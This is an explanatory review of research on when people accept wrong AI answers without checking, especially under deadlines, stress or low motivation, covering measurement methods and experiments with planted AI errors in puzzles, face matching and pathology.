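# Overreliance on AI answers under time pressure, stress and low motivation

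## What counts as overreliance, and when checking is worth the time

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when that output is wrong. Most people encounter the problem through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting what comes next, and their wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as their right ones. Checking an answer before using it takes time and effort, and researchers have started to study whether people check less under a deadline, under stress, or when they do not much care about the result.

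Students are an obvious group to study because nearly all now use these tools. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, cite an annual survey of UK undergraduates in which the share using AI in at least one way rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026, with 94% using generative AI to support assessed work.

Suppose one such student is writing a history essay and asks a chatbot when Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire. The chatbot answers 1807, the year Parliament banned the slave trade. Parliament didn't pass the act abolishing slavery itself until 1833. The student pastes the answer into the essay without checking it.

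Pasting the sentence is reliance, which means acting on an AI's output. Trust is an attitude that makes reliance more likely, but Hossain and Nawmi, following the automation researchers John Lee and Katrina See, note that it is not the same as reliance. The student may doubt the date and still paste the sentence because the essay is due at midnight.

Pasting the chatbot's answer counts as overreliance only because the date is wrong. If the chatbot had answered 1833, pasting it would have done the student no harm. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance on LLMs as users accepting incorrect recommendations. It also cites a stricter definition, which requires that the person would have chosen better alone. A student who had no idea of the date overrelies by the first definition but perhaps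 not by the second.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong decisions that a person agrees with. Someone who accepts eight wrong answers out of ten has an overreliance of 80%. A low figure does not prove good judgement, since a person who rejects everything scores zero. Rejecting a correct answer is underreliance, so it helps to know the follow rate, the share of AI answers that a person adopts, separately for right and wrong answers. Rejecting the AI's answer and giving another is an override. An override can also be wrong, for example if the student distrusts 1807 and writes 1820.

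Verification is any act that tests an answer before use, such as opening a source, searching elsewhere or working the problem out. The verification rate is the share of AI answers that a person tests. Noticing that an answer comes with links does not count, because an answer with links can still be wrong. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that GPT-5 cited at least one web address in 97.8% of its responses to news questions and still got 15% of the questions wrong. Across the six chatbots tested, how often a chatbot cited sources was not significantly related to its accuracy.

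### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even evidence in plain view. Psychologists described it in pilots and other operators of automated equipment long before chatbots existed. They distinguished errors of commission, in which the operator acts on a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because no alarm sounded. With a chatbot, pasting a wrong date is an error of commission, and failing to notice that a summary leaves out half of an argument is an error of omission. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, whose terms Hossain and Nawmi use, defined misuse as accepting automation despite its errors and disuse as neglecting automation that would have helped. The cockpit comparison is limited because an alarm gives one recommendation that later proves right or wrong, whereas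 an essay develops over many exchanges and often has no single answer to accept or reject.

A common explanation of the bias comes from dual-process theory, which Vasconcelos and colleagues trace to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. The theory divides thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and effortful. System 1 gets people through most of the day with shortcuts that produce predictable mistakes. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues review suggests that overreliance on LLMs often arises when users stay in System 1, and some researchers now use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny. On this view, the student pastes 1807 because it looks like the right sort of date and nothing prompts a second look. People do switch to System 2, but the theory does not readily predict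 when. For example, Vasconcelos and colleagues observe that people rarely send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss.

### A rule for when to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues started from that observation and treated overreliance as a choice, whereas others had treated it as an inevitable product of human cognition. In their framework, a person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer or accept it without checking. The person weighs the effort and time each option takes against its likely benefit, often without realizing it.

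Five studies with a total of 731 people tested the framework. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot runs. When the AI gave only an answer, people accepted more wrong answers on medium-sized mazes than on small ones, as one would expect if larger mazes take more effort to check. In some conditions the AI's route was also highlighted, so a wrong answer appeared as a line running through a wall. The line made no difference on small and medium mazes but reduced overreliance on the largest ones. In a separate study, higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

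A fixed habit of deferring to machines would not produce this pattern. The experiments are weaker evidence of how much people overrely on AI in other settings, because each maze had one right answer in plain view, the AI was not a chatbot, and participants had practised with it and seen it fail.

The same reasoning fits into one line. Checking is worth the time when

p × d × L > v × t

where:

- p is the chance that the answer is wrong
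- d is the chance that a check catches the error
- L is the later cost of an uncaught error, in minutes
- t is the number of minutes that a check takes
- v is the value of a minute now, compared with a minute later (v = 1 means that they are worth the same).

The left side is the number of minutes a check is expected to save, and the right side is the number of minutes it takes. People don't normally calculate this before pasting a date, but the comparison helps organize the evidence because an experiment on deadlines, stress or motivation usually changes one of these terms more than the others.

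Suppose one in twenty of the answers the history student gets is wrong (p = 0.05). Looking up the date takes two minutes (t = 2) and catches a mistake four times out of five (d = 0.8). If the student misses a wrong date, rewriting the argument built on it takes an hour (L = 60). The expected saving from checking is 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. With v = 1, this is slightly more than the 2 minutes the check takes, so checking is only just worth the time.

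If a deadline doubles the value of a minute, the 2 minutes spent checking count as 4. The saving is still 2.4 minutes, so checking is no longer worth the time. A more accurate chatbot has the same effect even without a deadline. If p falls to 0.02, checking takes 2 minutes and saves only 0.96. A student who checked a hundred such answers would spend 200 minutes to save 96.

Skipping a check can therefore be reasonable, and a reasonable person will sometimes paste a wrong answer. The percentage measure of overreliance doesn't distinguish that person from someone who never thinks of checking. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that measures based only on final results cannot distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". Skipping the check is worrying when errors are likely or would have serious consequences. In the example, checking is worth the time once p exceeds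 0.042, or about one wrong answer in 24. With the deadline, that threshold rises to one in 12.

The rule ignores the chance that a mistaken check leads the student to throw away a correct answer. Its L also covers only the loss from errors, and a student may lose more by not learning. Hossain and Nawmi point to a randomized experiment in which writers with AI help improved their essays more than others did but showed no advantage in what they learned. Someone who pastes a correct paragraph saves time but may miss the learning the essay was meant to provide. The rule also overlooks that skipping a check can harm someone else, such as a colleague who acts on a pasted summary that contains an error.

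### How often chatbots are wrong

Whether checking is worthwhile in the example depends on p, which varies a good deal with the chatbot and even more with the question. Suzgun and colleagues measured p for factual news questions over 14 days in February 2026. They gave six commercial chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC News stories in six languages. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, made an error on about one question in 22, and GPT-5 on about one in 7. If those rates held for the history student, Gemini's would be just above the tipping point for checking, and GPT-5's would make checking worthwhile even under the deadline.

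Real questions rarely come with five options to choose from. When the team removed the options in a trial on a single day's questions, accuracy across the chatbots fell from 86.9% to about 70%. Accuracy fell further when a question contained one subtle falsehood. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, four leading models normally scored between 88% and 96%, but on these questions Grok 4 dropped to 70% and GPT-5 to 19%. A student who asks why the act of 1807 freed the slaves is making this kind of mistake. But news only hours old is a hard test, and a date in a textbook should be easier.

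Other measurements vary just as widely. In its 2025 figures for ordinary ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled, OpenAI found at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and 11.6% of those from gpt-5-main. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) used a much harder test. In January 2026, its testers tried 11 chatbots on ten false claims then spreading online, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but recurring faults included outdated policies or figures presented as current, and rules from one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere.

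Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, tests factual recall in more recent models. The company removed the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The other 32% can include questions that the model declined to answer. Getting no answer is irritating, but it doesn't give a student a false date to paste. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. A model with that rate that got 60 out of 100 questions right would give fewer than two wrong answers.

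A p of 0.05 is thus a fair guess for a well-put question to a good chatbot, but much too low for disputed news, local rules or anything that changed last month. Users don't see these error rates. Suzgun and colleagues remark that a system that fails 5% of the time encourages reliance in a way that one that fails 30% of the time does not. A habit of not checking that makes sense for easy questions may carry over to hard ones, where the answers look just as good.

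### Where time pressure, stress and low motivation enter

Time pressure means having less time than the task seems to need, whether because of an imposed deadline or the person's own sense of hurry. It raises v. In the student's case, checking is no longer worthwhile once v exceeds 1.2. If a deadline is so close that the student doesn't have two minutes to check, the size of L no longer matters.

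Stress is the bodily and emotional response to demands that seem too great to meet, and it can occur without a deadline. Its most plausible effect is to lower d. An anxious student may open the encyclopedia, see 1807 and the word "abolition" on the same page, and close it satisfied. With the other terms unchanged, checking is no longer worth the time once d falls below about 0.67. Stress of this sort could leave the verification rate unchanged, so a researcher who only counted checks would miss the harm.

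Low motivation lowers the L that a person feels. A student who expects nobody to read the essay closely may treat the hour of rewriting as if it were ten minutes, which reduces the expected saving to 0.4 minutes. The higher pay in the maze experiments had the opposite effect because it made a correct answer worth more. A real deadline changes how much a minute is worth, so a student who skips the check to hand in on time may be right to do so. Indifference does not change the actual L, because if the date is wrong and someone does read the essay, the rewriting still takes an hour.

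## How experiments measure whether people check

A student can hand in a wrong date because they never checked the chatbot's answer in an encyclopedia, or because they checked and misread the entry. To tell which happened, researchers need to know which of the chatbot's answers are wrong and observe what people do with them. A good chatbot makes too few mistakes for this, so researchers usually plant errors.

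### The planted-error design

Researchers first choose a task with a known answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Factual questions are harder to use because their answers can change. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) asked which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment, but Guyana overtook it afterwards.

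Next, the researcher makes some of the AI's answers wrong. Shaw and Nave did this by giving hidden instructions to a live chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. When someone asked about the current puzzle, the chatbot gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. Otherwise it behaved normally. The choice between the two answers was random, so the wrong ones didn't fall mainly on the harder puzzles. Difficulty matters because people think a model is less accurate when it fails on an easy task than when it fails on a hard one, according to earlier work cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026). An error planted in an easy question could therefore make people more suspicious of the AI for the rest of the experiment.

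Participants do the task, and the researcher scores their answers. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who opened the chat adopted 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Someone who could always tell them apart would have adopted all of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

A comparison group without AI is also useful. In the same study, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The planted errors were answers that people tend to think of anyway, so some of those who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better estimate of the harm from access to a wrong chatbot than the share of people who gave its answer.

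### What each measure captures and misses

The most common measure, and the easiest to score, is how often people follow the AI's wrong answers. It doesn't show how people reached their answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates skepticism (realizing that an answer may need checking), verification and reliance. It also distinguishes attempting a check from succeeding at it. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. So in most of this literature, claims that people "didn't check" are inferred from the answers they gave.

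An override doesn't show whether the person looked the answer up, already knew it or guessed. How often people override the AI also depends on how much work it takes to give a different answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. Some of them may have noticed the error and left it uncorrected.

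Clicks on sources come closer to verification. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Participants interacted most with ChatGPT's references, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The sample is tiny, and mouse activity is an imperfect measure of attention. Someone can read a link's address without hovering over it, or click on it and read nothing. Counting clicks also misses anyone who ignores the links and searches elsewhere.

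Logging visits to other sites records the web searches people make to check an answer, but not checks they make on a phone, in a textbook, with a friend or by calculating in their head. A log also can't show whether they understood the pages they visited.

For essays and summaries, which rarely have a single right answer, researchers can count the planted errors left in the final text. This count doesn't reliably show which errors the writer noticed, because they may have cut a sentence with an error in it to save space, or doubted an error they left in but been too rushed to look it up. Keystroke and paste logs help to show how a remaining error got into the text.

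Self-reports are easy to collect and can cover months of ordinary use. They also produce much higher figures than click counts do. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of surveyed users said they cross-check AI outputs against external sources. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI and found that most verify responses at least some of the time. People may exaggerate, but these figures could be accurate even if clicks are rare, because they are shares of people, whereas a verification rate is a share of answers. Someone who checks one answer a month counts the same in these surveys as someone who checks every answer.

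### The denominator problem

Two researchers can record the same behaviour and report very different rates. Suppose a chatbot is set to give a wrong answer in 200 trials, and people consult it in 100 of them. They open a source in 30 of those 100 and correct the error in 20 of the 30. In the other 80 trials where they consulted it, they adopt the wrong answer.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
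| Overreliance, consulted trials only | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |
| Overreliance, all trials | 80 ÷ 200 | 40% |
| Verification rate | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| Success of checks | 20 ÷ 30 | 67% |

The 80% is how often people follow a wrong answer once they have asked for it, while the 40% is how often they follow one across all cases where the chatbot would be wrong, including those where they never ask. Shaw and Nave found similar rates. When the chat was set to be wrong, people opened it in 52.8% of trials and followed it in 79.8% of those, which is 42% of all trials with a wrong chat.

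Studies of pressure can miss an effect if they look only at trials in which people consulted the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot is always wrong, and a deadline leads people to consult it in 150 trials instead of 100. If they still adopt 80% of its answers, the rate of overreliance in consulted trials would not change, but the number of adopted errors would rise from 80 to 120. Stress could also reduce how often checking leads to a correction. If people still opened a source in 30 of 100 consulted trials but corrected 10 errors instead of 20, the verification rate would stay at 30% while overreliance in consulted trials rose from 80% to 90%.

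### A study that logged people's checks

Yazan and colleagues recorded checking in more detail than most studies do. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the results of 199. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. The page already showed an answer to each question from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. Some participants had a neutral chatbot and others had a warm one, which gave the same answers but added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". Participants could write to the chatbot, press a button for a Google search or use any other site. A Chrome extension logged the web addresses they visited.

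On any one question, between 62% and 64% of participants visited at least one other page. About 55% visited an ordinary website, and between 18% and 25% visited another AI source, such as a different chatbot or an AI summary in a search engine. Just over a fifth wrote to the chatbot they had been given. Over the whole experiment, 72% visited at least one page, and 13% neither visited a page nor wrote to the chatbot. Pages the chatbot had linked to made up only 1% of the ordinary pages visited, so counting only clicks on its links would have missed nearly all the checking.

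Most of the 199 people consulted ordinary websites either for every question (82) or for none (63). People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Neither the accuracy of the answer nor the chatbot's warmth had a detectable effect on whether people checked.

Checking also helped less than one might expect. The odds of a participant answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The number of ordinary pages people visited was unrelated to their accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues think that participants often treated a single page that agreed with the chatbot as enough. Such pages were easy to find because the team had used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who looked up the animals could easily find a page that wrongly named Asian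 elephants, as the chatbot did, instead of bottlenose dolphins, so d in the checking rule was low.

People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with a second AI tool, but the evidence for this is thin. The same person did no better on questions where they used more AI sources than usual, so the people who consult several may just be more accurate to begin with. When the chatbot was wrong, which is when a check matters, visits to other AI sources were not significantly related to accuracy.

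The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. Yazan and colleagues stress that this effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for correct answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so warmth may make people more agreeable in general. Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

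The verification rate of over 60% is probably higher than it would be in everyday use. Most people who started the survey left after learning about the extension, and those who stayed knew that it was recording them. Every question also had a search button beside it. The researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, which is a sensible way to remove careless participants but can also remove the people who rely on the chatbot most.

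### Checking an answer against a video

Checking an answer against a video takes longer than checking it against a page of text. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) had 917 people answer nine questions each about videos up to about four minutes long. Some had only the videos, and others also had an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible but false answers in the third. The researchers counted participants as having watched the relevant segment if they played more than half of it.

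When the assistant gave false answers, participants who hadn't watched the segment were right only about 20% of the time. Those who had watched it scored 5 to 9 percentage points below people without AI. Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 throughout. Some people became suspicious and turned to the video after asking the AI. They did this for 15.7% of answers on short videos, up from 7.9%, and 13.8% on long ones, up from 9.9%. Participants chose whether to watch, so the gap in accuracy may partly reflect more careful people watching more.

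### How researchers create pressure

To create time pressure, researchers usually put a countdown on the screen. Shaw and Nave gave one group 30 seconds per puzzle and another group unlimited time. Other experiments allow only 5 or 10 seconds. Many people overrun the limit unless the software enforces it, but if it does, researchers have to decide how to score unanswered questions. Shaw and Nave scored them as wrong, so a lower score under the deadline can mean that people ran out of time, not that they thought less carefully.

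Mental load reduces the attention people can give a question without reducing the time they have to answer it. Participants memorize a pattern of dots in a grid, answer a question and then pick out the pattern from several others. Remembering the dots uses some of the working memory they need for reasoning.

To study emotion, researchers often tell people to rely on their feelings instead of logic. This makes their answers more intuitive but doesn't necessarily make them anxious. An experiment on stress needs something more unpleasant, such as having people give a speech to a panel of judges.

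A manipulation check tests whether the time pressure made the task harder. Shaw and Nave removed the chatbot for one randomly placed puzzle. People with a 30-second countdown solved it 32.6% of the time, compared with 46.9% of those without, so the deadline made the puzzles harder. Without this check, a finding that the deadline had no effect on reliance might only mean that 30 seconds was plenty of time.

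Researchers can also ask participants directly. Yazan and colleagues had people rate their chatbot's warmth on a seven-point scale. The warm chatbot averaged 5.66 and the neutral one 4.78. The manipulation worked, but because the neutral score was also above the midpoint, the experiment compared a warm chatbot with a slightly less warm one. Participants' ratings of their own thinking are less dependable. People told to use reason may report more reasoning without solving more problems, and a memory load can lower someone's score without their noticing.

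### Unrealistic error rates

The chatbot was wrong about half the time in both Yazan and colleagues' experiment and Shaw and Nave's, while the history student's chatbot was wrong only one time in 20. The practical reason for planting so many errors is to collect enough responses to wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues collected 1,194 answers, and 597 of them followed a wrong answer from the chatbot. At an error rate of 5%, only about 60 would have.

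High error rates in an experiment can make people look more careful than they usually are. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites older automation research in which operators monitored a system less as its failures became rarer. Someone who catches a chatbot making three mistakes in ten minutes has a reason to check the next answer, but most users of a good chatbot don't get that warning. The video experiment partly avoids this problem because its assistant was reliable for two rounds, but after that it gave false answers almost every time.

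The chatbots' high error rates in these experiments exaggerate how much harm a chatbot does overall. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people with access to AI averaged about 51% accuracy across trials with correct and faulty AI answers, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If the chatbot had been wrong only 5% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have averaged 69%.

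### Hypothetical answers

Some experiments describe a situation and show participants an "AI-generated answer" they didn't ask for. In Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw objects that this is different from letting people decide whether, when and how to consult a live assistant. He recommends giving participants a real chatbot they can choose to use, with the researcher controlling its accuracy only on the item being studied.

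Shaw is right that a hypothetical answer can't show how often people turn to a chatbot or what they ask it. This matters less if the aim is to learn what people do with an answer already in front of them, such as the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results whether or not users want them. Showing everyone the same answer also avoids a selection problem. When the chatbot is optional, the people who open it may be those who find the puzzle hardest. If a deadline changes who opens it, comparing how often people follow its answers with and without the deadline means comparing different groups of people.

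### Low stakes

Participants in laboratory experiments usually lose little by giving a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues, for example, paid £12.50 an hour plus £0.10 a question. If the hourly pay is a fixed sum for the expected time, as is usual on Prolific, a two-minute check takes time worth about 42p. Even if the chatbot is wrong half the time and the check catches four in five errors, checking raises expected pay by only 4p, which is too little to justify the time on financial grounds.

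Most of them did, so pay is not the only motive. Participants may want to do well or fear that the researcher will reject careless work, and these participants also knew that software was logging their visits. The topic can matter too. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that participants were skeptical of medical answers regardless of the signs of confidence or sources that accompanied them. Low stakes probably make people check less than they would for an important decision, while being observed probably makes them check more. People in a laboratory could therefore check more or less often than the student at home. Comparing two randomly assigned groups in the same experiment is safer, because both are paid and observed in the same way.

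## Deadlines when an AI recommendation is already on the screen

Some systems show their answer before anyone asks for it. A passport officer may see a face-recognition system's result beside a traveller's photograph, and a search engine may put an AI summary above its links. Because the answer is already on the screen, a deadline can't change who sees it, and the person can only accept or reject it.

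### Matching faces in two seconds

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people in the US to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Even in good conditions, people typically get 20% to 30% of such pairs wrong when they don't know the faces. Each participant judged 78 pairs across three blocks, which showed the faces for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and gave a final answer. They had unlimited time to respond but couldn't look at the faces again.

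The system was right on 92.3% of the pairs, as participants were told in the instructions. The researchers had planted six errors, two in each block.

| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People changed their answers significantly more often with a two-second deadline than with a ten-second one, almost always to match the AI's recommendation. Most of these changes were improvements because the AI was usually right.

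Hua and colleagues also predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors under time pressure, but they found no significant increase. Wrong advice reduced accuracy in every block, by a relative 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. This pattern is in the predicted direction, but two errors per block are too few to be conclusive. The faces were gone when people considered the advice, so they could check it only against memory. Over the whole experiment, they switched to match the system on 16% of the pairs where it was right and 18% of those where it was wrong.

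The effect of time pressure did not appear with easier faces. In Hua's honours thesis, *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), 56 psychology students had the same three viewing times. They got 84.5% of the pairs right before they saw any advice. They changed 8.2% of their answers at two seconds, 6.7% at five and 7.1% at ten, but these differences were not significant. Hua and colleagues later suggested that advice can add little on this easier test because people already do so well.

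People also accept wrong advice about faces when they have plenty of time. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, 2026) showed participants the AI's prediction alongside the faces from the start and set no deadline. The AI was right about 93% of the time. Participants often failed to dismiss its errors, and as a group did no better than the AI alone.

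### Advice before or after a person's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier experiments in which people could check the AI's advice. Participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens by following on-screen rules about symptoms, and the AI gave a short reason for its recommendation. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, which gave it an accuracy of 70% with half marks for second-best answers. Swaroop and colleagues counted overreliance whenever someone gave the same answer as the AI and that answer was second-best or wrong, so their measure is broader than accepting wrong answers.

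Some participants saw the AI's advice with the question, and others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. Those under time pressure had one clock for the whole session and a 60-second clock for each alien. The 60-second clock turned red when it ran out, but participants could continue.

In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks throughout or without them. The table gives each result without the clocks first, then with them.

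| When the advice appeared | Accuracy | Seconds per question | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Before the person's answer | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After the person's answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When the AI's advice came first, time pressure significantly raised overreliance, by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). When the advice came second, the increase was smaller, and Swaroop and colleagues describe it as marginal. In another group, which got a random mix of early advice, late advice and none, overreliance was 50% without time pressure and 44% with it.

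The increase in overreliance barely reduced overall accuracy. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were about as accurate as those who saw it second, and 14 seconds faster per question. They copied more of the AI's bad recommendations, but they also benefited from its good ones, and choosing a second-best medicine still earned half marks.

The smaller experiment, with 159 people, gave a weaker result. Each person worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between working with a clock and without one. When the advice came first, overreliance rose from 51% to 56% under time pressure, which was not significant. Accuracy fell from 74% to 72%, and the time per question fell from 48 to 39 seconds. When the advice came second, overreliance rose from 37% to 42%, accuracy stayed at 75%, and the time per question fell from 65 to 56 seconds. The comparison probably understates the effect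 of the clock, because people who had worked with one kept up the pace in later shifts without it.

How much people overrelied early on predicted how much they overrelied later. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into those who overrelied more and those who overrelied less. In the larger experiment, a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten, with and without the clocks. In the smaller experiment, a person's group in the first half predicted their group in the second. However, when that experiment's first shift had no clocks, behaviour in that shift did not predict behaviour in the next three. Personality questionnaires did not significantly predict who would overrely.

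The people who overrelied less were more accurate than both the AI and people working alone, but those who overrelied more were not. On hard questions under time pressure, the group that overrelied more scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came second, although this comes from an exploratory analysis.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Face matching and alien medicine were new to most participants, so they might have had little confidence in their own answers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an estimate from a real AI model. About half of the model's estimates were very accurate, and the others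 included some large errors. For half of the images in each round, a bar counted down ten seconds and the image blurred before time ran out, though experts could still answer late.

The team measured reliance with an index that compares three numbers:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

Here "first" is the expert's estimate without AI, and "final" is the expert's estimate with it. The index is 0 if the expert repeats the first estimate and 1 if the expert adopts the AI's. If the expert's first estimate is 30% and the AI's is 50%, a final estimate of 40% gives an index of 0.5.

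Mean reliance was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, across 280 assessments in each condition. Rosbach and colleagues compared each expert's averages and found a significant difference (p = 0.005) using a one-tailed test, which looks only for a change in the expected direction. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the same data in *Stuck on Suggestions* with a two-tailed test and got averages of 0.48 and 0.54 (p = 0.017). The difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is small. In the example, raising reliance from 0.49 to 0.55 would move the final estimate from 39.8% to 41%.

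Experts abandoned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 19 of 280 assessments in each condition, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. These wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but the team did not test this difference. The 280 assessments include some where the AI was right, so 19 out of 280 is not the rate at which experts followed wrong advice.

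### Two explanations for the increase

A deadline might make people give the advice more weight, so that a rushed pathologist accepts a number they would otherwise have questioned. In that case, people should also accept more of the system's errors. A deadline might also make people's own judgement worse, so that they disagree with a good system more often and have more mistakes for it to correct. Many of the extra changes to their answers should then be corrections.

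For experiments that record a first answer, the two explanations correspond to two parts of a simple product:

share of answers changed = share of first answers that differ from the AI's × share of those differences in which the person gives way

Worse judgement raises the first part, and giving the advice more weight raises the second.

There is good evidence that people judge less accurately when hurried. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) found that people matching faces without AI became less accurate when the target time fell to around four seconds per pair. In Swaroop and colleagues' larger experiment, people without advice were 15 percentage points less accurate with the clocks than without them.

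Worse judgement also seems to explain much of the increase in changed answers in Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment. With ten seconds to look, people got 32.4% of their first answers wrong and changed 14.8% of all answers, or about 46 changes for every 100 wrong answers. With two seconds, they got 37.2% wrong. At the same ratio, they would have changed 17.0% of all answers, and they actually changed 17.7%. This estimate is rough, because people who disagreed with the system were right when it made an error. But Hua and colleagues give the same explanation, and it fits the earlier test with easier faces, where neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly with viewing time.

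Someone who has only glimpsed two faces has good reason to be less sure, so even if hurried people switched to the system's answer in a larger share of disagreements, that would not show that they overvalued its advice. When the system was right, participants who had guessed switched to its answer on 30% of pairs, while those who had felt certain switched on 7%. A fairer test would compare first answers given with the same confidence and see whether hurried people switch more often, especially to wrong advice.

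The pathology data appear to favour the other explanation. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the expert's fell from 0.57 to 0.50. However, experts seem to have faced the countdown on the same images in both rounds, and their unaided estimates were worse with it. A rushed first estimate is a poorer guide to what the same expert will think two weeks later, so the AI's fitted weight could rise even if the expert paid the AI no more attention. The reliance index has a similar weakness, because an expert who ignores the AI but happens to give a different estimate the second time still scores above zero.

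Swaroop and colleagues' clearest result doesn't distinguish between the explanations either. People who saw the advice first never recorded an answer of their own, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with it.

A better test would limit time at only one stage, as Cao and colleagues did in an experiment described by Swaroop and colleagues. Giving people less time before their first answer did not consistently increase reliance, and giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it. This may be because changing an answer takes effort, so hurried people tend to keep the answer already in place, which is their own if they answered first and the AI's if the advice came first. That would also fit the larger rise in overreliance that Swaroop and colleagues found when the advice came first.

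### When following the AI more is right

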